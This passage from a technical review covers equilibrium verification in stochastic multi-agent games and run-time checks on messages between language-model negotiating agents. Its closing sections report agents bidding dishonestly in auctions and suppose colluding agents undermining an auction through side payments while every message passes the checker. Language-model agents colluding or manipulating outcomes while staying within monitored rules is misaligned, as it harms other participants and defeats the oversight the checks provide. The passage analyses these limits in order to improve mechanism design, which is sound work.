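On the largest grid, computing an equilibrium instead of assuming a hostile opponent roughly doubles the time, and so does adding intervals to the hostile analysis. Computing an equilibrium with intervals takes more than 700 times as long as the hostile analysis without them. The filter that tests equilibria for stability is probably the reason, since the hostile analysis with intervals also has to find nature's worst choice but doesn't need this test.

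In other models, the number of states is a poor predictor of the running time. The next table gives the average number of actions for each of the two sides.

| Model | States | Average actions | Equilibrium, exact probabilities | Equilibrium, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium access | 10,591 | 1.91 and 3.63 | 578 | 614 |
| Medium access, more energy | 33,886 | 1.94 and 3.75 | 1,148 | 6,109 |
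| Aloha with a deadline | 413,035 | 1.0002 and 1.0005 | 4.0 | 3,306 |

The Aloha model is by far the largest, but with exact probabilities it takes only four seconds, because in nearly all its states neither side has a choice. He and Parker conclude that the time depends more on the number of actions per agent than on the number of states.

The paper reports that the equilibrium analysis with intervals finished within two hours for models of up to 0.4 million states and 1.3 million transitions. The 0.4 million figure may be a mistake. It comes from the table's entry for the Aloha model, in which users wait longer after each failed transmission, up to a limit of 3. But the paper's list of model sizes gives 413,035 states for a limit of 4 and only 72,566 for a limit of 3, and the average numbers of actions in the table also match the smaller model. Either way, the Aloha model is much larger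 than the medium access models.

With intervals, the hostile analysis handled larger models, with more than 2 million states and 10 million transitions, within the same two hours. In the main comparison, it took at most about twice as long as with exact probabilities. For the largest Aloha model, it was slightly faster with intervals (4,261 seconds against 4,670) because the values converged in fewer iterations. The exceptions were two versions of a network model in which one side has up to 16 actions. The larger version has only 714,849 states but took about 11 hours.

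All of these games have two sides. In medium access, for example, two of the three users form a coalition. The figures therefore don't show how long it would take to analyse five cars with five different objectives.

Uncertainty also lowers the welfare that a designer can guarantee. On the 12×12 grid, the robots' success probabilities add up to 0.49 with exact transition probabilities but only 0.40 with intervals. An uncertainty of one percentage point per transition reduces the total by nearly a fifth, because nature can choose slightly worse probabilities at every step.

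### Decision diagrams

A verifier can handle more states by storing sets of them as binary decision diagrams instead of listing each state. A binary decision diagram is a graph that represents a set through a series of yes-or-no questions about the bits that encode each state, and it stores identical parts only once. With five cars on ten-cell roads, for example, no car is in its first cell in 59,049 of the 100,000 states. A diagram can represent this set with only a few questions per car, taking the cars one after another. A variant ends in numbers instead of yes or no, so it can also store probabilities and payoffs.

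*Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) tests this on games in which agents take turns. For a model of a robot moving safely around a human, with 17 million states, PRISM-games built the diagram in 4.8 seconds, while the version that lists every state ran out of memory. For a smaller model with 8.7 million states, building the diagram took 2.7 seconds, and the version that lists every state took almost three hours.

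Solving the game benefits less from the diagrams. For an investment game with 2 million states, they reduced the time from 125 to 23 seconds, but for a scheduling problem with 9.6 million states, they increased it from 32 to 111 minutes. This is probably because states take on different values during the calculation, which leaves fewer identical parts to merge. These times are for games against hostile opponents. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also describe an extension to equilibria but give no times for it.

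In a turn-based game, the algorithm only has to take the highest or lowest value over one agent's actions, and it can do this for all states at once by combining decision diagrams. When agents move simultaneously, it has to solve a separate one-shot game in each state. Parker wrote in 2023 that it was unclear how to adapt the diagrams to this case, because methods for solving one-shot games typically don't work on them. A designer could model the agents as taking turns, but the second to move would then see the other's choice. In the radio channel, the second user could always avoid a collision by waiting whenever the first transmits, which real users cannot do.

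### Abstraction and identical agents

If all the agents are alike, a model doesn't need to record which one is where. Counter abstraction only stores how many agents are in each position. For n interchangeable cars on ten-cell roads, this reduces the number of states considerably:

| Cars | States with individual positions | States with counts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 2,002 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 92,378 |

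To check an equilibrium, the algorithm also has to track a car that might deviate. The model can record that car's position separately and count how many of the other nine are at each position, which gives 486,200 states for ten cars.

The disadvantage is that all cars in the same position have to use the same strategy. Even an exact search among these symmetric equilibria can miss the one with the highest welfare, which may treat identical agents differently. In the radio channel with two slots, taking turns gives a total of 2. If both users have to use the same strategy, the best they can do in equilibrium is choose their slots by tossing coins. Half the time they then transmit in the same slot, where each message gets through with probability 0.5, so the expected total is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

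Assume-guarantee methods divide the model into parts instead. They verify each agent assuming that the others behave in a certain way, and then check that the others do. For an equilibrium, these assumptions would also have to cover how the others react after an agent deviates. Parker judged in 2023 that progress on counter abstraction and assume-guarantee methods in probabilistic model checking had been limited.

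### Neural networks inside the model

A real vehicle often uses a neural network to interpret sensor data. Its surroundings also vary continuously, so the model has infinitely many states. In neuro-symbolic games, the network sorts these states into finitely many observations, and ordinary rules determine which actions an agent can take after each one.

In an example from the 2022 overview by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, two aircraft may be on a collision course. Four real numbers describe the situation: the difference in altitude, the two climb rates and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated horizontally. Every second, neural networks in each aircraft select one of nine instructions, such as "do not climb". Each pilot then chooses one of three accelerations. A pilot's trust in the system may change depending on whether the pilot followed the previous instruction. The pilots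 reached a safe vertical distance sooner in equilibrium than predicted by the analysis that assumed hostile behaviour.

From a given starting point and within a time limit, the aircraft can reach only finitely many states. But the number of possible joint action sequences grows ninefold with each second, from 6,561 for four seconds to about 3.5 billion for ten. Without a time limit, it is undecidable whether such a system can reach a given set of states, even if there is no randomness.

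For hostile opponents, *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) divides the continuous states into regions according to what the networks observe. The method covers two agents. For equilibria, *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) shows that working backwards from the last step can yield arbitrarily bad equilibria. The agents in the two-stage game lose a third of their welfare for the same reason. The paper instead proposes an approximation that solves a series of nonlinear programs and aims for the highest welfare over the whole time limit. In 2022, the only software for these games was prototypes.

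### Checking messages between language-model agents

The aircraft's networks have nine possible outputs, whereas an agent built on a language model writes text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of just 100 tokens. The agent's objective is also unclear, because prompting it to maximise a payoff does not ensure that it will.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) therefore checks only the messages that agents send. Its method is for agents that communicate through Agent2Agent, a standard introduced by Google. The standard specifies how messages travel but does not require negotiations to follow sensible rules.

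In the bargaining protocol, every message has to be an offer, an acceptance or a rejection in a fixed format. A program between the two agents returns any message that breaks a rule, for example by changing the deadline. It flags suspicious offers, such as one that is worse for the sender than its previous offer, but still passes them on. In the auction protocol, only the auctioneer may see the bids before bidding closes, and the winner has to pay what the rules prescribe. The work per message doesn't depend on how many conversations are possible.

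Albayaydh and Zhao tested the bargaining protocol with two agents who divide 100 units each of goods A and B. Agent 1 values A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and agent 2 has the opposite values. Total welfare is 400, the maximum, if each agent gets all of the good it prefers, and 300 if they split both goods equally. Each row of the table covers 30 trials. Efficiency is total welfare divided by 400, averaged over the trials that ended in an agreement.

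| Model | Rules | Agreements | Efficiency | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 90% | 0.753 | 0.102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | protocol | 100% | 0.758 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | protocol with checks | 100% | 0.782 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout | none | 93% | 0.761 | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Scout | protocol | 100% | 0.835 | 0.066 |
| Llama 4 Scout | protocol with checks | 100% | 0.828 | 0.058 |

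With checks, average efficiency rose slightly for one model and fell slightly for the other, but with so few trials, both changes could be due to chance. Outcomes also varied less with checks. This difference is probably real for Llama 3.1, but for Llama 4 Scout it is too small to distinguish from chance. Even with checks, Llama 3.1 did little better than the 0.75 efficiency of an equal split.

The number of agreements without rules is also an underestimate. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three failed conversations for Llama 3.1 and found that two had ended in agreements their software had missed. In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs among themselves, and only one of 24 trials succeeded. Both models were well behind the best available in 2026, so stronger agents might do better.

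### What run-time checks can say about equilibria

A run-time check can establish that a particular conversation followed the rules. This is useful when a theorem already shows that the rules give agents good incentives. For instance, honest bidding is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction only if the auctioneer charges the winner the second-highest bid, and a run-time check can enforce that payment rule.

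It can't establish that the agents are in equilibrium, because that depends on what they could have gained with strategies they didn't use. In the auction, three bidders valued an item at 40, 65 and 90, and the bidder with the highest value won in all 30 trials with each model. That bidder always bid 90 with Llama 4 Scout, but with Llama 3.1 it did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. If the others bid honestly, any bid above 65 wins the item at a price of 65, so a bidder who offers 75 has nothing to gain by changing its bid. The agents can therefore be in equilibrium without being honest, although Albayaydh and Zhao see the dishonest bids as a failure of the auction's guarantee in practice. Bidding 75 is still riskier than bidding 90, since it would lose to a bid of 80.

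Agents can also follow every rule and still undermine the auction. If the bidder with a value of 65 agrees to bid 0 in return for a side payment, the winner pays only 40, and every message is valid. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that their checks can't detect manipulation through wording that stays within the required format. In real negotiations, the checker usually has no access to the agents' true values, so it can't calculate total welfare.

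However, checks can help sustain an equilibrium. They leave a record of who sent what, like the public log of button presses in the drone example, so the agents know whom to punish.

The rules that the checker enforces are part of the game and can change its equilibria. As printed, one rule of the bargaining protocol requires the two agents' latest claims to each good to add up to no more than 100%. If agent 1 starts by claiming everything, agent 2 can only make counter-offers in which it claims nothing. The resulting game is close to the Ultimatum game and gives a large advantage to whoever makes the first offer.

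An exact tool could find such problems before anyone uses the protocol. If agents can only claim shares in steps of 10%, there are 121 possible offers. A model that records both agents' latest offers and the turn number has about 117,000 states for eight turns. Only one agent moves at a time, so existing tools for turn-based games can easily handle a model of this size. The designer could verify the model's equilibria and then use run-time checks to keep the agents within its rules. The designer would still have to assume that the language models pursue the payoffs in the model.
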